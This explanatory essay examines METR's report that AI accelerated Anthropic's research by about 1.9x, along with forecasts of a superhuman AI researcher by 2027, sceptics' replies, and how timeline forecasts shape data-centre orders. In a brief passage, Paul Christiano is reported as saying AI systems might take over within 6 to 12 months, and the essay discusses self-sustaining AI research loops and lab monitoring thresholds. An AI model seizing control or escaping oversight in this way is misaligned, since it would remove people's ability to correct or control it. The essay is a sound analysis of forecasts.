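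METR measured the pace of progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method also used to compare pupils who sat different tests. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on a single scale, even though few models have taken every benchmark. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores from an earlier period and another to those from a later period. If scores rose by 10 points a year in the first period and 19 in the second, progress would have sped up by a factor of 1.9.

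METR estimated that factor for Anthropic's models since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If it is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. The estimate partly reflects models that the public has not seen, and had been about 1.7 without the latest internal models. thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could still have argued that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the trend. Anthropic finished training the three newest models between July and October.

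The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternative analyses METR tried, and at the low end almost nothing has changed since 2025. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is its scores catching up with its true level, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges the speedup to be around 2 on well-specified tasks, and it wouldn't be surprised by anything from about 1.3 to 3.

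A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted so long. METR believes that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, "perhaps" 80%. It based this figure partly on ruling out other causes and partly on staff reports that it considers hard to interpret, so the figure is much less certain than the benchmark trend.

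Anthropic's AI was still mostly assisting people. METR reports that it couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers had seen "signs of life". On METR's evidence, the feedback loop has started but still involves people, and nobody has yet observed the fully automated case to which the formula for r applies.

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, in compute for experiments or anything else, that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. In the dispute over compute, this supports the side that expects the loop to continue. But a shortage of chips could cancel much of the gain from better AI without stopping progress. METR also changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

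### How far outsiders can check it

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to describe in a table what it couldn't discuss, including the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of the bottlenecks. Readers can therefore see how METR got from benchmark scores to the 1.9 figure, but they mostly have to trust METR on the 80% figure.

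Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. His concern is reasonable if the findings are correct, since whatever is speeding up Anthropic's research would probably work elsewhere too.

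Bot Mutiny lists other problems METR disclosed. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period of contact and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticises a company's redactions.

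Some of the uncertainty would remain even if Anthropic published everything. The index covers tasks that a computer can score, so it is weak evidence about work where success is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, and its progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low, including that Anthropic may be closer to automating its research than METR believes.

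### From 1.9 to 1.7

The AI Futures Project needed a figure for AI's contribution alone. With progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate, the extra progress is 0.9, and if AI is responsible for 80% of the extra, the speedup due to AI is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

or about 1.7, the figure in Lifland and colleagues' November post. With METR's 1.4 for all developers the same sum gives 1.3, and with the ends of METR's informal range, 1.3 and 3, it gives 1.2 and 2.6. If AI accounted for only half of the acceleration at Anthropic, the answer would be 1.45.

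Speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times requires a much larger speedup in labour, as the November post emphasises. To finish the ten-week project 1.7 times as fast, a team has to finish in 5.9 weeks. It still spends four of those weeks waiting for chips, so it has to do its six weeks of work in 1.9 weeks, or about 3.2 times as fast. Under Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, so large a speedup by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi. The group estimated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

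### Six routes to a date

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to work out what the speedup implied for the arrival of SAR.

| Method | Main assumption | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speedup that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's ratings of its research tasks continue their trend | Late 2027 |
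| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capabilities index adds a larger factor of speedup than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | The loop sustains itself without new chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match the 1.7 estimate count | Median of February 2027 |

The methods based on research taste, labour uplift and automation levels leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, which should make their dates too late, other things being equal. But staff may overstate how much AI helps them, which would bias the labour method towards earlier dates. Davidson, who studies how such a loop might unfold, gets superintelligence in around a year. His model shows how fast a self-sustaining loop might go, but it assumes the disputed point that r is above 1, which is what would make the loop self-sustaining.

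The authors got the February date by filtering simulations, which is a legitimate way to learn from new evidence, but the simulations that remained are unusual. In the median one, AI already has the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is somewhat at odds with METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions on its own. When the authors also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, which they thought likely, the forecast moved later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is still very fast, because the part above 1 grows from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months.

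Five of the six methods give dates within 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them rely on METR's report or on figures from inside Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress turned out to be less unusual than it seemed, several of the dates would move together. The authors published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to change the broad conclusions. They also investigated why their old model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion, which gives them less reason to trust the new one.

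All the authors came to think SAR was likely in 2027, and Lifland moved his median from about 2030 to 2027. The lower end of their 35–65% range for TED-AI before 2028 is compatible with this, because TED-AI has to come after SAR, and SAR might arrive late in 2027.

### Who else changed their minds

thezvi, who gave SAR in 2027 somewhat less than even odds, would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, even with no slowdown. On this view the METR report was weak grounds for such a large revision, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months, and people who found it surprising should have shortened their timelines earlier. thezvi also worried that some readers had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a possibility.

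Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, went further than the AI Futures Project. According to thezvi's summary, he said in talks and a podcast after the report that very rapid progress was close and that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. He and the AI Futures Project both called for a pause.

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from outside Anthropic. OpenAI's small increase in its own pace and Naam's data on the short tasks that AI handles in practice do not directly contradict METR. Anthropic might have got further than OpenAI, and AI could be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks while still struggling with the messier work Naam has in mind. But SAR would have to do the messy work too, so a doubled pace of improvement that holds only for tasks with clear instructions and automatic scores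 would be a poor guide to when SAR will arrive.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic has set a threshold at which its AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that before its models reach this threshold, the company plans to have made them harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

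METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi.

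Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold now depends on what counts towards it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation, read the November report as showing that it has. If only AI's contribution counts, the central estimate of 1.7 falls short of two, though METR's range of uncertainty easily includes values above and below two. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report within weeks giving Anthropic's analysis and its position on the threshold.

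OpenAI uses a different test. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework set the High level for AI self-improvement at the point where a model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra is the first model the company has released externally to reach High. Sol, the smaller model, did not reach that level. A model could meet this threshold whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI is fast or slow, and the designation does not include a speedup figure to compare with METR's 1.9.

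Google's leaders have been even less precise. On 14 October, its co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later, its chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected more of this over the next twelve months. therandomarchivist's *2027* takes these remarks as a sign that AI research could become autonomous in 2027. But Brin was describing researchers and models working together, as METR found they were doing at Anthropic in October.

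## Reasons to expect superintelligence later

Most surveyed experts and forecasters expect human-level AI well after 2027, commonly in the 2040s. If they are right, superintelligence will probably come even later.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asked experts and superforecasters about AGI in one of its regular surveys, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The experts were AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and the superforecasters were people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

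The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Someone who held all of these views would give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Their overall median would fall in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish AI research, collected its latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The median date moved from 2060 in its 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. The earliest dates come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast.

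| Forecasters | When they answered | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| FRI's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2042 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | A general AI system, with some skill at robotics | October 2032 |
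| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |

### Why the dates are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. To count as AGI for FRI, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecast date is when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If a company had a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 but kept it private, FRI's milestone would not yet have been met. But forecasters who expect SAR in 2027 mostly expect the other abilities to follow within a few years, so the strict definition can't explain the full two-decade gap.

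The survey answers are also old. AI Impacts collected its answers before *AI 2027* came out. FRI's survey closed three days after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, and six months before METR reported on its work inside Anthropic.

Experts also seem slow to revise their views. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) opened its survey, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Within three weeks METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. That forecast implied 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, or one every 18 to 23 months, when METR's trends showed one every three to seven months. FRI had already concluded in an earlier survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that the median expert was probably underestimating benchmark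 progress by a wide margin.

The panel's ratings of AI's future importance have risen slightly. FRI asked members to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8. Among members who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that a group's average can shift because different people are answering, a problem FRI avoided by comparing the same people's answers.

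A real disagreement remains after these allowances. The superforecasters expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years before the experts did, yet their date for AGI was only three years earlier than the experts'. They apparently think AI will reliably do a day's programming in 2028 but need about two more decades to match professionals in all other fields. The AI Futures Project expects that progress to take a few years at most, because it thinks AI will be doing the research. The experts on the panel also disagree with one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

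### Whether test scores carry over to ordinary work

Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a way to score the result, which most work lacks. Second Thoughts' May 2025 post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models were beating people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most jobs. It argues that METR's first paper on time horizons was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. METR's trend has since become steeper, which weakens that argument, but critics now have much better evidence about how AI does on messy work.

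In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on the tasks that AI does inside their companies. Naam uses these data to calculate the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

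Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about 3.3, which AI would close in about seven months if horizons double every four months. *AI 2027* also recognises that real work might be harder than the benchmark, and its required horizon of months or years leaves some room for this. Delaying its forecast by the whole gap would therefore count part of the gap twice.

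Naam's claim that the gap is widening is more damaging to the 2027 forecasts. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts had projected. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours would take nearly five doublings. AI would reach eight hours in mid-2028 if each doubling took four months, but not until late 2031 if each took twelve. However, five months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and staff may give the models more awkward tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

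### Success half the time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that METR's best-known chart shows the length of tasks that AI completes only 50% of the time. He considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI, and few employers would accept a worker who failed at half of their assigned tasks.

When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figure was no better than that of older models. Fitting METR's curve to those two figures gives a steepness, β, of about 0.58. The table extends the curve to higher success rates and shows how long it would take to reach 4 hours 49 minutes at each rate if horizons doubled every four months.

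| Success rate | Task length | Wait until this reaches 4 hours 49 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | None |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 14 months |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 22 months |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 45 months |

METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon, so the last row depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Still, it shows that a forecaster who accepts METR's trend but requires near-perfect work could arrive at a date nearly four years later than one who requires success half the time.

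Since Marcus's objection became common, the 80% horizon has grown quickly too, from 27 minutes to more than three hours in under six months, although METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements. Unreliability also matters less when the work is easy to check. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success and a computer can recognise success, at least one of seven attempts will succeed 99% of the time. Repeated attempts help with proofs and with code that has good tests, but not when it is hard to tell a good result from a bad one or when the attempts all fail for the same reason. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the two-hour tasks, so trying again would not have helped with those.

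With a curve this shallow, a low success rate today is also weak evidence about the next few years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. If freelance projects followed the curve above, a model with a 5% success rate would need a little over seven doublings to reach 50%. At four months per doubling, that would take about two and a half years, until after 2027.

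### Whether current methods lack something

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to lead AI research at Meta, argues that large language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system that learns mostly by predicting text doesn't acquire a good enough model of the physical world to plan in it as people and animals do. Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need to be combined with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules, as a calculator or proof checker does.

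Results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with the strongest versions of this objection. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems, using an average of three hours of computing per question at its "Pro" level, according to Zvi's *AI #189*. In November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025 the median expert on FRI's panel had given AI only a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of these problems by 2040.

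The proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, but a machine-checked proof is much less likely to contain a hidden mistake than an ordinary proof of the same length.

Lean is a symbolic tool, so this gives Marcus some support. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, an automated summary of his argument, he had already suggested that such tools might explain recent gains better than larger models do. He may be right, but this is a poor reason to expect superintelligence late. If engineers can supply the missing part by connecting existing models to existing software, the delay may be short.

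LeCun's point about the physical world is less affected, since a proof requires no knowledge of how objects behave. But AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, so a company might build an SAR despite this weakness and then use it to look for the missing method. This reply fails if AI also needs the missing method to acquire research taste. METR's finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions by itself is consistent with that possibility, but the same finding would also be expected shortly before AI gained that ability.

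### Sceptics' replies to the METR report

Sceptics replied to METR's November report within weeks, and the most detailed replies accept that Anthropic has sped up but dispute the cause.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made one of these arguments in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Anthropic's scores sped up by about as much, but only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the change at OpenAI, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The change at Anthropic could therefore have come from the same training method a year later, rather than from coding agents.

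This would explain why OpenAI has recently found only a small increase in its pace. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI has taken over from other causes since late 2025, but much of the evidence for that judgement is not public, and METR says the evidence has several plausible interpretations. Future scores should help distinguish the two explanations. If reinforcement learning caused the change, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new, steady rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, progress should keep getting faster.

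Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. He uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour L and on the compute C available for research and development:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If AI doubles research labour (L), more ideas need testing, so the company has a strong reason to double experimental compute (C) as well. Progress then doubles, but without the extra compute it would have risen only by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. AI labour therefore accounts for 46% of the extra progress in this example, and Tadepalli's estimate for Anthropic is also below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute used for experiments. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano,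 who also find that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

If AI's share is 45%, the AI Futures Project's calculation gives a speedup of 1.4 instead of 1.7. AI arguably deserves some credit for the part due to added compute too, because Anthropic would have had less reason to add it if AI hadn't produced more ideas to test. But if every round of the feedback loop needs a matching increase in compute, the loop can go no faster than the company can obtain chips, which would make the fastest forecasts less likely.

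In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) questions the motives behind the report, noting that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion and that an "intelligence explosion" is part of the promise of the AI boom. He also describes METR as close to the industry it monitors. Anthropic did have a financial interest in how the report looked, and it decided which evidence readers could see. But METR took no payment, and its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also considered the most dramatic evidence, the staff polls behind the twelvefold productivity figure, to be very weak, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

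### Slow adoption

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which became the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and contrast their view with treating AI as something like a separate species (quoted in Watters, 2026, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*).

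Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is largely about what happens after an invention works. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms, professions and regulators to need a similar adjustment to AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that people who came round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it, since the thesis doesn't depend on any one model being weak.

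When Claude Mythos Preview set a record on METR's chart in May 2026, Pethokoukis (2026) argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a record would not by itself persuade companies to hand work over to AI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who worry about rapid progress, also say in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that people need time to fit AI into their work, and that gains on benchmarks don't always carry over smoothly to practical use.

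Programming is the main exception to the slow adoption of AI, as the rapid growth of Claude Code's revenue shows. Programmers could adopt AI quickly because they already worked on computers, could test the results and didn't need a regulator's permission. Hospitals and courts would find this much harder.

The AI Futures Project has a good reply about the date of superintelligence. The feedback loop only requires AI companies to adopt AI. Anthropic's researchers already use Claude heavily, so slow adoption by banks or hospitals would not delay an SAR unless it cut off the money for more chips. A superintelligence might also do much of the work of fitting itself into other organisations. But it couldn't make people trust it or make legislatures act faster, so the normal-technology argument is still much stronger as a forecast of economic effects than of capability.

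### Late capability and late impact

A sceptic can expect superintelligence to arrive late without expecting the same of AI's economic effects, or vice versa, so investors need to know which claim the sceptic is making.

| | Customers adopt AI quickly | Customers adopt AI slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by about 2028 | Demand for chips could exceed any plausible supply | AI companies own extraordinary systems but may wait years for the revenue |
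| Superintelligence in the 2040s or later | Ordinary AI models can still fill the data centres | Chips may become obsolete before enough paying work arrives |

Slow adoption could lose investors money even if the 2027 forecasts are correct. A company that borrows to buy chips must repay its loans on a fixed schedule, and newer chips will be more efficient by the time its customers have reorganised to use AI. If a superintelligence spends its first years on research inside the company, the company will need more financing to make those repayments.

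A delay in superintelligence matters less to an investor who never counted on it. The owner of a data centre needs tenants who can pay the rent, and who might earn that money by selling coding assistants. FRI's experts put AGI around 2050, but on average they also gave a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by 2040. An investor who agreed with them could reasonably finance a data centre today, but would be unwise to pay a price that only superintelligence in 2027 could justify.

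## How a forecast becomes an order for compute

AI companies have to order data centres a year or more before they can use them. In December 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that data centres take one to two years to build, so he already had to decide how much compute to buy for 2027. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, a newsletter report of his remarks, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and would end 2025 at an annual rate of $8–10 billion. Amodei couldn't confidently predict even 2026 revenue, which he thought might be $20 billion or $50 billion. Anyone who orders compute this far ahead is betting on how capable AI will be when the data centre opens and how much customers will pay for it.

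### When one more gigawatt is worth ordering

A company can order a gigawatt it turns out not to need, and pay for idle machines. Or it can fail to order one it does need, and have to turn customers away. Call the yearly cost of an idle gigawatt Co and the yearly loss from a missing one Cu. If p is the chance that the company will need the gigawatt, then ordering it avoids an expected loss of p × Cu and risks an expected waste of (1 − p) × Co. The order is worthwhile when the first amount is larger, which happens when p is above

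p* = Co / (Co + Cu)

Each extra gigawatt is less likely to be useful than the one before, so the company keeps adding to its order until the chance that the next one will be useful falls to p*. Retailers use the same rule for goods that won't keep, and textbooks often explain it with a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before any customers arrive.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei in February 2026, and some of Amodei's rough figures give an idea of the amounts. He put the cost of a gigawatt at $10–15 billion a year. He also described a simplified AI company in which $50 billion of compute, used to serve customers, supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio a gigawatt costing $11 billion a year earns $33 billion, so a company without it forgoes $22 billion of profit. Some of the customers it turns away will not come back. If their departure costs another $8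 billion, the missing gigawatt costs $30 billion in all, and

p* = 11 / (11 + 30) = 27%

The company should therefore order a gigawatt if the chance of needing it is better than about one in four, even if it probably won't need it. If the shortage would also let a rival get ahead permanently, the loss might be $60 billion, which would lower the threshold to 11/71, or about 15%. Nobody knows what such a lead is worth, so a company can justify almost any order by assuming a large enough loss.

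### What a one-year delay does to the order

The invented forecast gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 35% chance by the end of 2028. At the end of 2026, a company is deciding whether to order ten extra gigawatts for the start of 2029, which it will need only if the milestone has arrived by then. The 35% chance is above the 27% threshold, so the company commits to paying $110 billion a year.

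Now suppose the company's forecasters see a disappointing model and move every date back by one year. The chance falls to 20%, so the company should not order any of the ten gigawatts. The order's expected result in 2029 changes from a gain of about $34 billion to a loss of $28 billion. A company that fears a rival's lead, and so uses the 15% threshold, should place the order under either forecast.

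A one-year change is small for these forecasts. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from 2030 to November 2027 in the eight months to August 2026. Most real decisions are less abrupt than the example, in which all ten gigawatts depend on a single event. A company that expects demand to rise with each improvement in its models would reduce its order after bad news rather than cancel it.

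Data centres also last longer than a year. Even under the later forecast, the milestone has a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and 45% by the end of 2030, so the ten gigawatts could well be useful eventually. But if the company orders a year later, it can still have them for those years, and it will know more and can get newer chips. It should therefore decide whether to order now based on the value of the first year of use, unless waiting would lose it its place in the queue.

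### Companies with another use for the chips

The $11 billion cost of an idle gigawatt applies only if the company has no other use for it, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has one. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five, seven or more. He wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases. If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the spare compute to improve its existing business, where AI chooses the posts and advertisements users see. In the worst case, it would build more slowly for a while, until it needed all the capacity it already had.

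If a spare gigawatt is worth $6 billion a year to Meta's advertising business, Meta loses only $5 billion on it when there is no superintelligence to run. The threshold then drops from 27% to 5/35, or 14%, and to 8% if Meta also fears a rival's lead. Two companies with the same timelines can therefore place very different orders. However, advertising would presumably gain less from a tenth spare gigawatt than from the first, so it would offset a smaller share of the loss if Meta ordered far too much compute than if it ordered moderately too much.

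In July 2024, Sundar Pichai made a similar argument about Google's spending. Asked whether Google might build too much, he said that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", as Fierce Network reported. He added that even if Google did overinvest, the equipment would last a long time and the company could use it widely. He gave no date for superintelligence or AGI in that answer, and his argument holds without one as long as being at the front is valuable and Google can use surplus machines for other work.

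Zuckerberg's argument depends more on superintelligence. In September 2025 he said it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he saw more risk in building too slowly. Fortune (2025) reported this alongside Meta's plan to spend at least $600 billion on American data centres and operations through 2028. He didn't give a probability, but we can use the ordering rule to estimate what he has to believe. If there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive in time to use the buildings, and Meta will otherwise waste $200 billion, the spending is justified only if missing superintelligence would cost Meta at least $800 billion. At a 10% chance, it would have to cost Meta at least $1.8 trillion.

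Meta could probably survive a $200 billion mistake. That is about two and a half years of operating profit at the rate of the third quarter of 2025, when it made $20.5 billion. Zuckerberg also thought an AI bubble was "quite possible". In the interview quoted in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he compared the buildout with railways and internet fibre, whose builders were mostly right about the value of their projects. Many borrowed too much and went out of business when demand arrived a couple of years late. Whoever still had money could then buy their assets cheaply.

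A company can also reduce the amount it risks by ordering in stages. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors that the company was preparing sites so that it could add capacity quickly in later years, and signing partnerships that gave it options on more. In the round figures used earlier for an H100 data centre, the building and its power equipment make up about a quarter of the cost, or somewhat under $3 billion of the $11 billion a year. If Meta builds only that part now, a mistake costs it about $3 billion and the threshold is 3/33, or 9%. It can decide on the expensive chips later, using a newer forecast, as long as chips are available when it wants them.

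### The order that could bankrupt a company

The rule treats a loss of $100 billion as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of $10 billion, which is wrong for a company that the larger loss would destroy. Amodei explained the problem to Patel using Anthropic's growth. Annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If it kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could in principle order compute on that assumption, at $1 trillion a year for five years. The table compares that yearly bill with what the company would be earning when the compute arrived.

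| Growth in 2026 and 2027 | Annualized revenue at the end of 2027 | Share of the $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1 trillion | 100% |
| Tenfold, then eightfold | $800 billion | 80% |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | 25% |
| Tenfold growth, but a year late | $100 billion | 10% |

Amodei said that Anthropic would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion, and that no hedge could save it. He was willing to plan for hundreds of billions of dollars but not trillions.

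Patel found this hard to reconcile with Amodei's views on AI. Amodei gave about even odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI that matches Nobel Prize winners across many fields, would exist within one to three years. Patel asked why someone who believed this wouldn't buy every chip he could. Amodei answered that he was much less sure when the revenue would follow. Trillions in revenue might take another year or two, or conceivably five, because curing a disease, for example, also requires factories, trials and regulatory approval.

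Customers have to pay for the gigawatt, so p in the ordering rule is the chance that the AI exists and people are already paying for it on a large scale. If each of these steps has even odds of happening in time, p is 25%, just below the 27% threshold. Someone who sincerely expects powerful AI in two years can therefore reasonably turn down an order that depends on it.

Patel then objected that a company with such an AI could use it for AI research without waiting for customers. Amodei replied that adding compute to research brings diminishing returns. Raising research's share of a company's compute from 50% to 70% would only make the model 1.4 times as large. That seems right for model size, but it may understate the value of compute once AI does the research, because the chips would then run the researchers as well as their experiments. Even so, research doesn't cover the cost of the compute.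 Suppose Amodei's simplified company has $100 billion of compute and expects customers to spend $150 billion, but they spend only $75 billion. Three-quarters of the compute is then free for research, which may go very well, but the company loses $25 billion that year.

For these reasons Amodei described a second limit on Anthropic's orders. Sources reported that he said in December that the company wanted its purchases to be safe even in a "10th percentile scenario", meaning a case worse than about 90% of the outcomes he considers possible. Suppose a company thinks it has a 10% chance of needing less than 3 gigawatts for its customers and a 27% chance of needing more than 12. Under the first rule it would order 12, for $132 billion a year. If it then needed only 3, it would earn $99 billion and be $33 billion short before paying any staff. Under the second limit, a company without reserves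 could order at most 9 gigawatts. If competition cut its revenue per gigawatt by a third, it could order at most 6, which is why Amodei said that his margins determine how large a buffer he has.

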